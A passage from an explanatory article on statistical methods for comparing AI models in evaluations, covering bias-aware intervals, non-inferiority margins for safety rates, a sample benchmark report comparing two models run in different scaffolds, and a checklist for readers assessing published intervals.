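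The bias-aware interval runs from −3.6 to 1.6 points. It includes zero, but it also includes a drop of 3.6 points, which would raise the rate of unsafe responses from 5.0% to 8.6%, so the test has not shown that the models are equally safe. With only 100 requests and the same rates, the interval would run from −5.8 to 3.8. A developer who treats any interval that includes zero as a pass can therefore pass more easily by testing on fewer requests.

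Freeman gives the chance of detecting a real drop if the bias hides as much of it as the bound allows. For drops of at least twice the bound, it is

Φ((drop − 2B)/SE − 1.645)

In this example, the chance is 5% for a drop of 2 points, 64% for 4 points and 91% for 5 points. More requests would not raise the 5%, because a 2-point drop is at the edge of the dead zone.

A new model passes a non-inferiority test only if there is good evidence that any drop in safety is smaller than a set margin (the largest acceptable drop). With a margin of 2 points, the new model fails here because the one-sided lower limit is −1.0 − 1.0 − 1.6 = −3.6 points, which is below −2. A model that is really 2 or more points less safe passes this test at most 5% of the time, for any bias within the bound.

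However, safe models often fail too. If the two models are equally safe and the filters make no difference, the new one has a 26% chance of passing with 500 requests. About 3,100 requests would raise this to 80%. But if the filters made the new model look worse by the full 1 point, its chance of passing would stay at 5% however many requests the developer used. To be sure that an equally safe model will pass with enough requests, the developer needs a margin of more than twice the bound, or filters that differ less.

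The margin should depend on how much harm is acceptable. A drop from 95% to 93% safe responses means 40% more unsafe ones, which may be tolerable for mild rudeness but not for instructions that could help someone build a weapon. The data here would support calling the models equally safe only with a margin of at least 3.6 points in both directions.

Someone who can compare the losses from both errors may prefer to decide using probabilities instead of either rule. Suppose a company would lose nine times as much by wrongly replacing B with A as by wrongly keeping B. It should switch if the probability that A is no better than B is below 10%. That probability is below 10% under all three priors in the earlier table, even though the bias-aware interval includes zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that decisions based on their method are approximately the best possible for an analyst who accepts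 the prior.

### A sample report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said in January 2026 that consistent practices for AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The report below contains the information needed to check the running example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Model A's success rate minus model B's, with both in scaffold T, over the pool of programming tasks that the 500 test tasks represent |
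| Protocols | A ran in scaffold S and B in scaffold T. Both had one attempt at each task, the same time limit and the same automatic grading. Every attempt finished. |
| Results | A solved 400 tasks (80%) and B solved 375 (75%). A alone solved 41 and B alone solved 16. |
| Difference | 5.0 percentage points in A's favour |
| Standard error | 1.5 points: the standard deviation of the 500 task-by-task differences, divided by √500. The tasks come from unrelated sources. |
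| Ordinary 95% interval | 2.1 to 7.9 points, allowing for random error only |
| Bias bound | 3 points in either direction. Scaffold S changed three earlier models' scores by at most 2 points on similar tasks, and the bound is 1.5 times that. The evaluators registered it before scoring. |
| Bias-aware 95% interval | −0.5 to 10.5 points |
| Breakdown value | 2.5 points |
| Dead zone | True differences of up to 6 points in either direction, which this comparison might not detect with any number of tasks |
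| Conclusion | The results do not establish that A is better. They would if the scaffolds could have shifted the difference by no more than 2.5 points. |

The bound is the weakest entry, partly because the factor of 1.5 is a judgement. There is also a one in four chance that the scaffold affects A more than it affected any of the three earlier models, even if there is no reason to expect A to respond differently from them.

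*Introducing the b-value* (2026) calls the breakdown value of a test of zero difference the "b-value" and suggests using it to compare ways of constructing an interval. In the running example, the bias-aware interval has a b-value of 2.5 points. Extending the ordinary interval by the bound at each end gives only 2.1, so someone using this cruder method would give up the conclusion at a smaller bias bound than necessary.

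A one-line summary in the style of Chandrahas's library could read: "A scored 5.0 points higher than B on 500 tasks (95% interval 2.1 to 7.9 for random error alone; −0.5 to 10.5 if different scaffolds shifted the result by up to 3 points; breakdown value 2.5)."

### Checks for readers

A reader can test most published intervals with a calculator and a few questions:

- Does the headline match the estimand? A difference between two complete products does not show which underlying model is better.
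- Is the SE possible? For pass-or-fail tasks with one attempt each, the SE of a difference of d points is at least √(d × (100 − d)/n). With 5 points and 500 tasks, that is 0.97. An SE above the unpaired value of 2.6 would also be unusual.
- Do several tasks share a passage, template or code repository? If so, the evaluators should have used clustered standard errors.
- Does the half-width equal about B + 1.645 × SE? This works for a 95% interval if B is at least as large as the SE. A much shorter interval suggests a prior, a different confidence level or a mistake.
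- Does the bound cover every condition that differed between the models, and did the evaluators add the separate bounds or justify a smaller total?
- When did the evaluators choose the bound, and from what evidence? A bound just below the breakdown value is suspicious unless they registered it in advance.
- How does the breakdown value compare with measured effects of the same kind? A breakdown value of 2.5 points offers little reassurance on a benchmark where scaffolds have changed leads by 10 points.
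- How many comparisons did the evaluators make? Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after he corrected for all 36 possible pairs, although each would have been significant on its own. Applying a simple correction for 36 pairs to the running example would widen the bias-aware interval from 5.5 to 7.5 points either way.
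- Does a claim that two models are equal, or that one is no worse, come with a margin?
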